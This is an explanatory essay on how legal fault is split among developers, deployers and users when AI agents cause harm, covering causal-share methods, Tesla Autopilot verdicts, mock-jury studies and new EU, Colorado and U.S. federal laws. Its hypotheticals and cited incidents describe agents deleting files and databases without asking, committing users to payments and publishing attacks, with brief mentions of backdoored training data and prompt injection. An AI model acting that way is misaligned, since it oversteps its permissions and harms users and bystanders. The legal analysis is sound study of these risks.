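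Suppose the developer expects 5% of its customers to expose a live credential and half of all users to write vague instructions. When the credential is exposed, the defect's degree of responsibility is 1 if the instruction is precise and 1/2 if it is vague, so the average is 3/4. The developer's degree of blame is therefore 5% of 3/4, or about 0.04. If the developer learns from support requests that 40% of customers expose credentials, its degree of blame rises to 0.30, even though the training data hasn't changed. A court could use what the developer should have known instead of what it did know, but the court would first have to decide what the developer should have known.

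Herbosch points out that AI's unpredictability and opacity make the Hand formula hard to apply. The probability in particular may be little more than a guess for a new kind of failure. *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* raises a moral objection, arguing that people generally consider it unjust to impose serious risks on others for one's own benefit, even if the benefit exceeds the expected harm. The objection is strongest where strangers bear the risk, as did the client whose data disappeared, who gained nothing from the developer's decision to save $2 million.

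### From carelessness to percentages

The Hand formula shows whether a party was careless but not what percentage of the fault it bears. *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?* (Edelman, 2007) proposes a framework, based on the economic model of negligence, that juries could use to set this percentage.

In *Wassell v. Adams*, Judge Posner (1989) suggested comparing what it would have cost each party to avoid the injury. If the costs were equal, each would be 50% responsible. The jury had put 97% of the fault on a motel guest who opened her door at night to an attacker, and 3% on the motel's owners. By Posner's method, this implied that the guest could have avoided the attack for less than 1/32 of what it would have cost the owners. Posner doubted this but let the verdict stand.

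In the invented case, this method's result depends on how one counts the developer's costs. Correcting the data costs the developer $50 per customer, while the deployer would have to spend $200, so the developer would get 80% of their combined share. But no developer can correct the data for one customer alone. If one compares the full cost of $500,000 with the deployer's $200, the deployer would get more than 99%.

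Ferey and Dehez account for fault by giving the parties different weights in the Shapley calculation. This reproduces the result in *Webb*, but it can go wrong when one factor could have replaced another. If the developer gets three times the weight of each of the others, its share in the invented case falls from 17% to 15%, while the user's rises from 17% to 30%. In effect, the weights place the more blameworthy party later in the order. That increases the party's share when the loss requires every factor, because the last factor completes the loss. But if the defect comes after the credential and the instruction, the loss has already happened, so the developer gets no share for that order.

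It is safer to calculate the causal shares first, multiply each by a fault score, and rescale the results to 100%. In the table, an ordinary lapse scores 1 and the initial causal shares are in the ratio 4:1:1.

| Facts about fault | Scores: deployer, developer, user | Deployer | Developer | User |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone made an ordinary mistake | 1, 1, 1 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| The developer's tests had revealed the defect, and the fix was cheap | 1, 4, 1 | 44% | 44% | 11% |
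| An auditor had told the deployer to move the credential | 3, 1, 1 | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| The user knew about the credential and gave the instruction anyway | 1, 1, 4 | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| The user took reasonable care | 1, 1, 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The percentages move in the right directions, but the scores are judgments. Neither the Hand formula nor the reruns show that ignoring a test result is four times as bad as an ordinary mistake. The developer's share would be 29% with a score of 2 and 62% with a score of 8, and the higher share would make it liable for the whole loss in Pennsylvania.

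Blame and causal effect can be averaged instead of multiplied, as the trial judge did in the Tricolor shipping case. Averaging would raise the user's share in the second row of the table from 11% to 17%.

The last row is harder to judge. If the user was not at fault, the developer could argue that a blameless instruction would have caused the loss anyway, so the deployer should pay everything. American courts have disagreed about similar arguments. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920), a railway's fire merged with another fire of uncertain origin, and Minnesota's supreme court let the jury hold the railway liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage. A court following *Anderson* could assign the developer 20% of the liability, while one that insisted on the usual test would assign it none.

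### Liability for whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

Many economists would care more about preventing future accidents than about how much each party contributed to a past one. They think liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent it, and nobody wastes money on a more expensive precaution.

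Herbosch argues that this is usually the developer, which controls the training data, the design and the safeguards. It can also spread the cost among its customers by raising its prices. Herbosch adds that a developer cannot charge today's customers for benefits that society will only get later, such as safer roads once self-driving cars improve. Heavy liability could therefore delay useful products, which is a reason for society to bear part of the risk.

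The cheapest precaution may be one that nobody has been faulted for omitting. Suppose 300 of the developer's 10,000 customers have exposed a credential. Moving all of those credentials would cost $60,000, while correcting the training data would cost $500,000. If these were the only options, the deployers would be the cheapest avoiders. But if the developer could spend $20,000 on a check that stops the agent from using unfamiliar credentials, the developer would be the cheapest avoider. A court that considered only the three original failings would overlook that check.

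The argument becomes harder to apply when several parties must each take care. *Reforming Torts and Reducing Accidents* (Friedman, 2018) explains that economists call this a team production problem. Suppose the developer and the deployer could each spend $70 on a separate precaution, and each precaution would reduce the expected loss by $100. Both should do so. If the law makes the developer pay for every loss, the deployer has no financial reason to spend anything. If each pays half of every loss, a $70 precaution saves the party that takes it only $50, so neither acts.

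A negligence rule can solve this in theory. If a careful party pays nothing and a careless one pays for the whole loss, each has a reason to spend the $70. But the court must know what level of care to require from each party. Friedman describes a "liability-sharing rule", under which the shares depend on how much care each party took, even if neither should have acted differently.

Dividing damages fairly may also conflict with creating the best incentives. Ferey and Dehez note that the best incentives can require the wrongdoers to pay more in total than the victim lost. In a case like *Webb*, the bank might have to pay for the entire injury and the hospital for the entire amputation. The victim would be overcompensated unless the extra money went elsewhere, and the defendants could fairly complain that they had paid for more damage than they caused.

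People also do not respond to shared liability exactly as the models predict. In the laboratory experiment *Several liability with sequential care* (2022), pairs of players took turns deciding how much to spend on reducing the chance of a harm for which they would share liability. They departed from the predictions partly because they disliked unequal outcomes and responded to how the other player had behaved. Companies may be more calculating than people in a laboratory, but a deployer might still spend less on safety if it thinks the developer is neglecting it.

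### Who sets the weights in *Operational Agency*?

*Operational Agency* proposes a diagram for organising evidence of fault. It has a point for each human, company and AI agent involved, and arrows showing how they influenced one another. Each arrow has a label describing the influence, such as a design choice or a user's prompt, and a weight for its legal significance, such as heavy, moderate or light.

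Three features of the agent help set the weight. Its goals are evidence of what the people behind it intended, its ability to predict consequences is evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took. In the invented case, arrows would run from the developer, the deployer and the user to the agent, and another would run from the agent to the lost data. A test report showing that the agent deleted storage after errors would make the developer's arrow heavier.

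The article leaves the weights to the "trier of fact", which is the jury, or the judge if there is no jury. It suggests that a single internal email about a risk might justify a moderate weight, while a series of warnings that managers ignored for commercial reasons would justify a heavy one. It accepts any scale, including numbers from 1 to 5, but gives no rule for turning the weights into percentages. If the developer gets a heavy weight, the deployer a moderate one and the user a light one, the developer's share of the fault is 50% when these are scored 3, 2 and 1, but 71% when they are scored 10, 3 and 1.

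The article's analysis of a robotaxi accident shows how easily a diagram can leave out someone who contributed to the harm. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the victim into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car misread the collision and tried to pull over, dragging the victim about 20 feet. The article lists Cruise and its driving system as the key points but leaves out the human driver. Under the approach in *Webb*, that driver would pay for the initial injuries and probably for part of the harm from the dragging.

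The article also treats Cruise's investigation and recall after the accident as proof that the company should have known about the problem. They are good evidence that the software could not handle the situation, but weaker evidence of what Cruise should have known beforehand, because hindsight could make almost any causal link look important.

The framework does not address factual causation, so it cannot show that the loss required the credential but not the defect. It would be more useful alongside reruns, which could supply the causal shares while the diagram organised the evidence for the fault scores. A judge could also ask jurors to record a weight and their main evidence for each arrow before choosing percentages. An appeal court could then see whether the jurors had relied on a fact the evidence did not support, such as that a manager had read a warning.

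## How have juries and mock jurors divided the blame?

Juries don't have to follow a formula when they divide fault, so the shares depend largely on how jurors react to the evidence. The closest real examples are car crash lawsuits in which jurors weighed a driver's mistake against the manufacturer's actions. Researchers have also asked volunteers to act as jurors in invented cases about AI.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

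On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with the driver-assistance system Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured.

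Angulo and Benavides's estate settled with McGee, then took Tesla to trial. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The eight jurors deliberated for less than a day, according to Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025).

The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked geofencing to stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which argues for Tesla, lists these three features. The plaintiffs also said that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The judge had dismissed a manufacturing-defect claim before the trial, according to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*.

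Tesla blamed McGee alone. The Chamber says in its brief that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that a car designed to brake for objects outside its lane might also brake for hazards that do not exist and be hit from behind.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which also supports Tesla, says the case went to the jury only on strict liability. The jurors therefore had to compare a defective product with a careless driver. They gave Tesla a single share of the blame, so we can't tell from the verdict how much a missing camera alone would have counted.

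The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, and Tesla owed only its 33% share, about $42.6 million. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. Tesla's total came to about $243 million, or 74% of everything the jury awarded, so its 33% share of the fault is a poor measure of how harshly the jurors judged it.

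Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions evidence that may explain the punitive award, including Tesla's exaggerated claims about Autopilot and suggestions that the company had deleted crash data. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the evidence about data, Elon Musk's statements and other accidents had unfairly prejudiced the jury. If so, that evidence could also have raised Tesla's share of the fault.

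In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it (Jenkins, 2026, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, Electrek reports. On the jury's figures, that limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August.

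### The 1% verdict in the Riley case

Another Florida jury put only 1% of the fault on Tesla for the death of Barrett Riley, an 18-year-old who lost control of a Model S at 116 miles an hour in 2018 (WLRN, *Appeals court says Tesla only 1% responsible in lawsuit*). Two months before the crash, his parents had asked Tesla's mechanics to limit the car to 85 miles an hour. A few weeks after they set the limit, Barrett had them remove it.

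In 2022 the jury found Tesla negligent for removing it and set the damages at $10.5 million, of which Tesla owed 1%, or $105,000. The father also argued that the battery's design was defective, but the courts rejected that claim because his expert had not shown that a better battery would have saved Riley. The appeal on the battery did not concern the jury's 1% figure.

Two differences between the cases could explain much of the gap. Riley's family sued over the death of the speeding driver himself, and Tesla's fault lay in a mechanic's decision about one car. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had done nothing wrong, and their case concerned the design of every car of that model. The victim's role may also have mattered in an earlier trial, the first over a fatal Autopilot crash. Marquette Law School says the driver had been drinking and the jury found that Tesla bore no blame.

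Valerie Hans's research on civil juries (2000) found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were suspicious of injured people who sued. The higher standard would have hurt Tesla in all three cases, while the suspicion would have helped it mainly against drivers and their families.

The effect of a given percentage also depends on the victim's role. If McGee had been hurt and had sued Tesla, his 67% share of the fault would have kept him from recovering any damages in most states.

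### From driver assistance to AI agents

McGee was steering and accelerating, and the complaint was that Tesla's software had failed to stop him, whereas an agent that deletes a database carries out the harmful act itself. A driver also has a legal duty to watch the road and can brake at any moment. An agent's user needs no licence, has no comparable rules to follow and may be asleep, as Sebastian Heyneman was when his agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship.

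These differences should usually give an agent's user a smaller share than McGee's. An approval step brings the two shares closer, because a manager who approves a list of deletions without reading it resembles a driver who looks away. Many agents also have a deployer, who chose what the software could access. No one has that role when a driver buys a car for personal use, so the 67–33 split doesn't help estimate the deployer's share.

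### The "moral crumple zone" and experiments on machines

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human operator nearest to an automated system takes more than a fair share of the blame, which protects the technology. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. McGee's 67% was not necessarily more than his fair share, because he had control of the car and was looking for his phone.

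Nguyen and colleagues describe mixed results from experiments in the same period. Awad and colleagues (2020) studied cars in which a person and a machine shared the driving, and found that people blamed the machine less when both made mistakes. Franklin and colleagues (2021) found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Both results can be right, because dividing blame between two drivers of one car is a different task from comparing a machine with a person in the same situation.

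Other researchers asked whether the people behind a machine share its blame. Shank and DeSanti (2018) described real AI failures to participants. When a failure involved a moral violation, participants judged the AI's actions more wrong, but not the conduct of its programmers, its users or the organisation behind it. Lima and colleagues (2023) asked who should pay for harm caused by machines. Participants named both developers and users, but expected developers to pay more. People may therefore blame a machine and still expect those with money to pay, but neither experiment required them to reassign the machine's blame to somebody else.

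### What happens when jurors cannot blame the AI

Nguyen and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 199 American adults whom they recruited online. They first taught the participants the basic legal tests for fault. Each participant then judged two of four invented cases, in each of which the victim lost $100,000:

- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan clones an influencer's voice and shares the recordings, and a scammer uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
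- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition follows an AI system's diet and a friend's advice to fast.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers.
- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner tells an AI system to fix a slow website. The server is full, so the system deletes old files without asking. Most of them belong to a neighbour's electronics shop, which shares the server.

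Nguyen and colleagues call the company in each case the deployer, but it also developed the AI system. The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system.
2. The researchers told them that the AI system was not a legal person and could bear no fault. Participants then divided the fault among the other three.
3. Participants learned how the percentages would turn into payments and divided the fault again, while a calculator showed the sums.

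In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. They did so in 37% of answers about the data loss and 40% about the manuscript, but only 10% to 16% about the other two cases, where the company's system had not clearly contributed to the harm. One participant put 65% of the fault on the AI system for deleting files without checking with anyone, and declined to blame the company separately because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". People who thought AI systems had more human-like minds were at most slightly more likely to blame them.

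The questionnaire listed the AI system as a possible answer, which may have encouraged some people to choose it. Real verdict forms don't list it, so nobody can tell how much blame real jurors would have given the AI.

#### Two ways to measure the shift

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "leakage" for blame that moves from the AI system to the victim or user instead of the company. In their example, three participants judging the leaked manuscript case each began by giving the author 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the editor 35% and the AI system 15%. The table shows how they divided the fault once they could no longer blame the AI.

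| Participant | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 points | 0 points |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 points | 17 points |

The absolute measure assumes that the company should take on all of the AI system's 15%, as an employer takes on an employee's share. The first participant assigned the full 15% to the company. The second added 2 points to the author's share and 6 to the editor's, for a total leakage of 8 points.

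Under the proportional measure, the three remaining parties should instead keep their shares in the same proportion to one another. Dividing each original share by 0.85 gives about 12%, 47% and 41%. The second participant gave exactly these answers, so there is no leakage by this measure. The third participant gave the author and the editor a combined 70%, 17 points above the 53% expected under this measure.

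These shifts can be expensive for the author, who could claim $90,000 under the first participant's division but only $75,000 under the third's. If each defendant owed only its own share and the editor had no money, the author would collect $55,000 under the first division and $30,000 under the third.

Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, 71 (73%) showed absolute leakage. On the proportional measure, 26 of 95 (27%) showed leakage. This measure leaves out two answers that had put all the fault on the AI, because it can't be calculated for them. The lower figure is better evidence that people turned against the victim or user. The higher figure includes everyone who merely kept the other shares in proportion, which is how American courts usually divide an insolvent defendant's share. The higher figure matters most to someone who thinks the company should answer for everything its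 AI does.

Both figures are counts of answers, so they do not show how much blame moved in total. Every participant also received the same instruction before the second phase, so there was no comparison group that simply reconsidered its answers. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish the effect of removing the AI from the effect of ordinary second thoughts.

The results still add to Elish's idea, because they show that blame does not fall only on the person operating the machine. On the absolute measure, it fell on the user in 48 answers and on the victim in 40. In the data-loss case, participants in the second phase gave the shop owner an average of 41% of the fault, although the neighbour had used the AI. The researchers had deliberately made the shop owner careless, by having him manage the server and ignore two emails recommending backups. In one group of 51 answers, 17 put between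 50% and 70% of the fault on him, enough to bar his claim in a state with a 50% threshold.

### Do jurors change their figures to get round a threshold?

A juror who knows that one percentage point could defeat a claim might divide the fault differently. In the third phase, Nguyen and colleagues taught two-thirds of the participants one rule with a threshold. For example, the rule might bar a victim with any fault from recovering money, or make a company with at least 51% of the fault liable for everyone's share. The rest learned only rules under which payments rise and fall gradually.

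Few people moved their answers across a threshold, whether they had learned about it (10 of 258 answers, or 3.9%) or not (3 of 131, or 2.3%). No single rule had a statistically significant effect, but when the researchers combined all four and adjusted for the earlier answers, they found a small shift of 3.9 percentage points towards results that favoured the victim.

Those who crossed the threshold never mentioned the money in their explanations. One cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, and repeated the earlier reasoning almost word for word. Another raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51% by assuming, though this was not stated in the case, that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe.

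This was a weak test of some of the rules, because many participants were far from the threshold. Only 23% of the answers used to test the rule that any fault bars the victim's claim gave the victim between 1% and 20% of the fault, the range in which the researchers thought people might be tempted to lower it to zero. Evidence from real trials points to a larger effect. Best and Donohue (2012) found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on victims in states where that would bar the claim. But they compared different states, so something other than the rule may explain the difference.

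Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. This would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not in the 23 answers where blame shifted only to the victim, who would still recover less.

### Wide disagreement and round numbers

Even a simple accident can lead people to assign very different percentages of blame. Votruba (2020), in *Dividing Responsibility*, gave 210 people a few sentences describing a crash. Rick is speeding on a wet, foggy road when he hits a bus that has run out of fuel and is partly blocking the way. Participants divided responsibility among Rick's driving, the road and weather, the bus, luck and anything else.

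People who considered Rick negligent gave him 63% of the blame on average, but answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, was 27 points. Rick got more of the blame from people who tend to explain behaviour by personality than from those who look to circumstances, but these tendencies accounted for only about 6% of the variation.

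The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that people agree more on which party is more to blame than on how much more. Participants said whether each party had helped cause the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When one party looked worse on these questions, it received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. When two parties looked the same, their shares were within 10 points of each other in only 37% of comparisons, compared with 27% if shuffled.

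People also tend to choose round numbers. Of the 165 participants whose figures Votruba analysed, 130 chose a multiple of ten for Rick, and 29 chose another multiple of five. This tendency could decide whether a victim whom jurors consider about half to blame recovers anything, because a share of exactly 50% bars the claim in some states but not in others. The real verdicts are not all multiples of ten, but 33% and 67% appear to be one-third and two-thirds.

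Participants also put almost 18% of the responsibility in Rick's case on the weather, the road and luck, which, like an AI system, cannot pay damages. Jurors do not have that option and would have to divide that share among the people involved.

### From individual answers to a jury's verdict

None of these participants discussed the case with anyone before answering. Discussion could moderate extreme views or let one confident juror sway the others. If eight jurors differed as much as Votruba's participants and simply averaged their figures, the average would still have a standard deviation of about 9.5 points (27 divided by the square root of 8). Two juries could easily differ by 10 points on the same evidence, which is enough to move a party across a threshold.

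The participants also read only a paragraph or less, while the *Benavides* jury sat through a two-week trial with evidence about earlier crashes and the company's marketing. A short description leaves out the internal warnings and test results that could turn jurors against a developer, and the witnesses who could make a user's mistake seem understandable. Nguyen and colleagues recruited only people with at least a bachelor's degree, which excludes much of the jury pool.

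Real verdicts are limited in a different way, because the few cases that reach a jury are not a fair sample. Other lawsuits over Tesla's self-driving features have mostly ended in settlement or dismissal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Companies have good reason to settle the cases they expect to lose badly, and judges dismiss the weakest. A developer therefore cannot take Tesla's 33% as the share it would bear in a typical case.

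## How do new laws divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users?

A victim who can prove what went wrong may still recover nothing if the law does not cover that kind of loss or that defendant. New laws in the European Union and Colorado settle some of these questions in advance, and members of Congress have proposed other laws. None of them sets the percentage of fault each party bears. The EU's rules make the manufacturer liable for certain losses in full, while Colorado's divide fault between developer and deployer, but only in discrimination cases.

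### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It replaces a 1985 directive, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It was originally going to cover products placed on the market after that date, which would have left products released on 9 December under neither directive. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by applying the new rules to products placed on the market after 8 December.

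American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. This could protect volunteers who write an agent program, but a company that builds their code into a product it sells is liable for defects in that code.

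Under the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Unlike in many American states, the victim does not have to propose an alternative design. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes caused by a lapse of concentration.

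A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Software developers mostly lose this defence. They remain liable for defects caused by updates, continued learning or a failure to supply necessary safety updates, as long as the software is within their control, which it is for as long as they can supply updates. If an update in March makes an agent delete files, the developer cannot escape liability by proving that the January version was sound.

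The recitals also state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. That goes further than California's AB 316, which only bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy. But the product must still be defective, and the developer is not liable if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect.

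A developer might use this defence if its training data was poisoned. The general danger is well known, but the developer might show that no existing test could have found the particular backdoor. A court could reject that argument by treating the weak filtering of the data as the defect, because the developer could have discovered that weakness. Member states may remove the defence for particular types of product if the public interest justifies it.

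### Who counts as the manufacturer

When a company builds an agent by adding its own scaffolding to another company's model, a person harmed by the agent can sue both. The agent developer is liable for the whole agent, including a defective model. The model developer is liable if its model made the agent defective, unless it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or from the agent developer's instructions.

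Many agent developers are based outside the EU, so the directive also makes their importers and authorised representatives in the EU liable. A distributor becomes liable if it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

A business that merely runs an agent is not on the list. It joins the list if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it or puts it into service. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

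- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

A pharmacy that retrains a parcel-delivery agent to answer questions about drug interactions would probably meet both conditions. A company that leaves a password that gives broad access where an unmodified agent can find it would probably meet neither, however careless it was, so the victim would have to sue it under national negligence law.

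Fine-tuning is harder to classify. If a model developer sells fine-tuning as a service, the customer could argue that the developer consented to the change, which would keep the change within the developer's control. The developer could answer that it only made the change technically possible. Under the recitals, that does not count as consent in the related case of adding a component. The customer can also escape liability by proving that the damage came from a part of the product that the change did not affect. That would be difficult to prove for a model, because fine-tuning on insecure code, for example, can change its answers on unrelated subjects.

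### Help with proof

The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways. First, a victim who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in a form the victim can understand. Courts must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets. Defendants can also ask the court to order the victim to disclose evidence.

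Second, the court must presume certain facts unless the defendant disproves them:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose the evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | The product was defective |
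| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The first presumption is stronger than the American rule on lost electronic records because the victim does not have to show that the company meant to hide anything. The second presumption applies if the law requires a product to keep logs and the product cannot do so.

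The last presumption is the most useful for claims about training data. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of complexity, and victims can rely on the presumption without explaining how the AI system works. National courts often demand a high degree of probability, so a victim who could show only a 58% chance that bad data caused an error might ordinarily lose. That victim could now win because the data was a likely cause, though a victim who could show only a 37.5% chance probably still could not. The developer can dispute both the likelihood and whether the proof was excessively difficult.

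The disclosure rules apply to the parties in the lawsuit and do not regulate requests to outsiders. A victim who sues only the product developer may therefore be unable to use them to get the model developer's training records. This is a good reason to sue both developers if the evidence supports it.

### When the victim or someone else was also at fault

Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. Suppose an agent that orders medicines for a hospital confuses two units, and a patient suffers a €100,000 injury. A court finds the developer 60% responsible and the hospital 40%, because its staff skipped the usual check. The patient can collect the full €100,000 from the developer, rather than the €60,000 it would owe under several liability. The developer can then try to recover €40,000 from the hospital under national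 law.

The recitals apply the same principle when a hacker exploits a weakness in a product. A victim of prompt injection could therefore recover full compensation from the developer, but only if the weakness made the agent less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Since no developer can block every injection, courts will have to decide whether an agent with sensible limits is defective because one attack succeeded.

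A court can reduce or reject a claim if the victim's own carelessness contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of failing to install an update that would have prevented it. If the patient in the earlier example were 10% at fault for ignoring a clear instruction, the court could reduce the claim to €90,000. It could also reject the claim entirely, because the directive sets no formula or threshold.

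If several manufacturers are liable, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. If all the manufacturers are insolvent, member states may pay victims from a compensation scheme, but the directive does not require states to create one.

### Agent harms that the directive does not cover

The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It covers economic loss only when it results from one of these harms. Property used for both work and private life is covered, but data used even partly for work is not.

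| What the agent does | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Causes an overdose that injures a patient | Yes |
| Deletes a family's photos, which have no backup | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| Deletes photos that the family can restore free of charge | Usually not, because there is no material loss |
| Ruins a laptop that a freelancer uses for work and at home | Yes, for the laptop |
| Deletes the freelancer's combined list of clients and friends | No |
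| Wipes a company's customer database | No |
| Commits its user to an unwanted payment | No |
| Publishes strangers' private documents | Not by itself, though data protection law may help |

Most of the best-known agent incidents would fall outside the directive even if they had happened in Europe. PocketOS lost business data, and so did Professor Baude when an agent deleted his lecture notes. Sebastian Heyneman's loss in Davos was purely economic. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive because it is a company, and OpenAI could also argue that it had never put its experimental model on the market or into service.

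These victims have to rely on contracts or national negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, but later withdrew it. The directive would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault led to an AI system's harmful output. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the resulting gaps and the case for trying again. Recent incidents with agents have renewed the debate, including over harm that occurs during testing. But the withdrawn proposal dealt with proof, so it would not have set rules for how courts split fault between a developer and a deployer.

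### Colorado's rule for discrimination cases

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) includes a rule for dividing fault between developers and deployers. The law covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

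Colorado's new law covers an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that accidentally deletes their files. If the ranking breaks the state's discrimination laws, the court divides responsibility between the developer and the deployer according to their "relative fault". The law does not define that term or give a formula. The court can assign a share to the rejected applicant only if existing law allows it.

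The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the statute does not create joint and several liability. But the statute does not rule it out where existing law permits it, so an applicant may still be able to argue for it if the developer is bankrupt.

This rule makes the developer liable only for uses that it "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Suppose an employer buys an agent for sorting customer complaints but uses it to rank job applicants, and it ranks women lower. The developer would owe nothing under this rule. If the developer's brochure had shown the agent ranking applicants, the developer could owe a share even if the contract forbade that use, because the statute requires only one of the listed conditions to be met.

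The new rule is more lenient toward developers than ordinary product liability, which requires them to anticipate foreseeable misuse. A developer that merely knew employers were using its complaint-sorting agent for hiring might escape liability under the new rule, though the statute preserves other state-law claims against the developer.

The maker of a general-purpose model is even better protected, because it does not count as a developer if another company built the model into a hiring system without the maker's actual knowledge. The statute also excludes a conversational tool if nobody markets or configures it for such decisions and its usage policy prohibits them. But an employer that deliberately changes a general agent into a hiring system can become a developer itself.

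The new statute replaces Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required risk management programmes and impact assessments for high-risk systems, as Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* (2026) describes. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the new statute drops both requirements, along with the earlier act's duty of care. Those duties were meant to prevent discrimination, but the 2024 act had no rule for allocating fault when discrimination occurred, which the new statute makes clearer.

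Applicants will also lose the evidence from impact assessments, which could have shown that a company knew of a bias. Some records will remain, because developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and both must keep relevant records for at least three years. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, so applicants have to sue under existing discrimination law.

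### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the most detailed U.S. federal proposal, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), in September 2025. It would treat every AI system as a product and cover financial and reputational harm. People like Heyneman and Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, could therefore have claims that the EU directive would not give them.

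The bill would define "design" to include the choice of training data, training, testing, fine-tuning and unexpected behaviour. Including training data would largely settle the argument over whether bad data is a manufacturing defect. A developer would be liable for careless design, poor warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. Plaintiffs alleging careless design would have to show a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not repeat this requirement for strict liability, so the parties would probably dispute whether it applies there too.

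Its definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses an AI system, even for personal purposes. A deployer would be liable as a developer only after substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it. Giving careless instructions or excessive permissions would not be enough, but a victim could still try to bring a state negligence claim.

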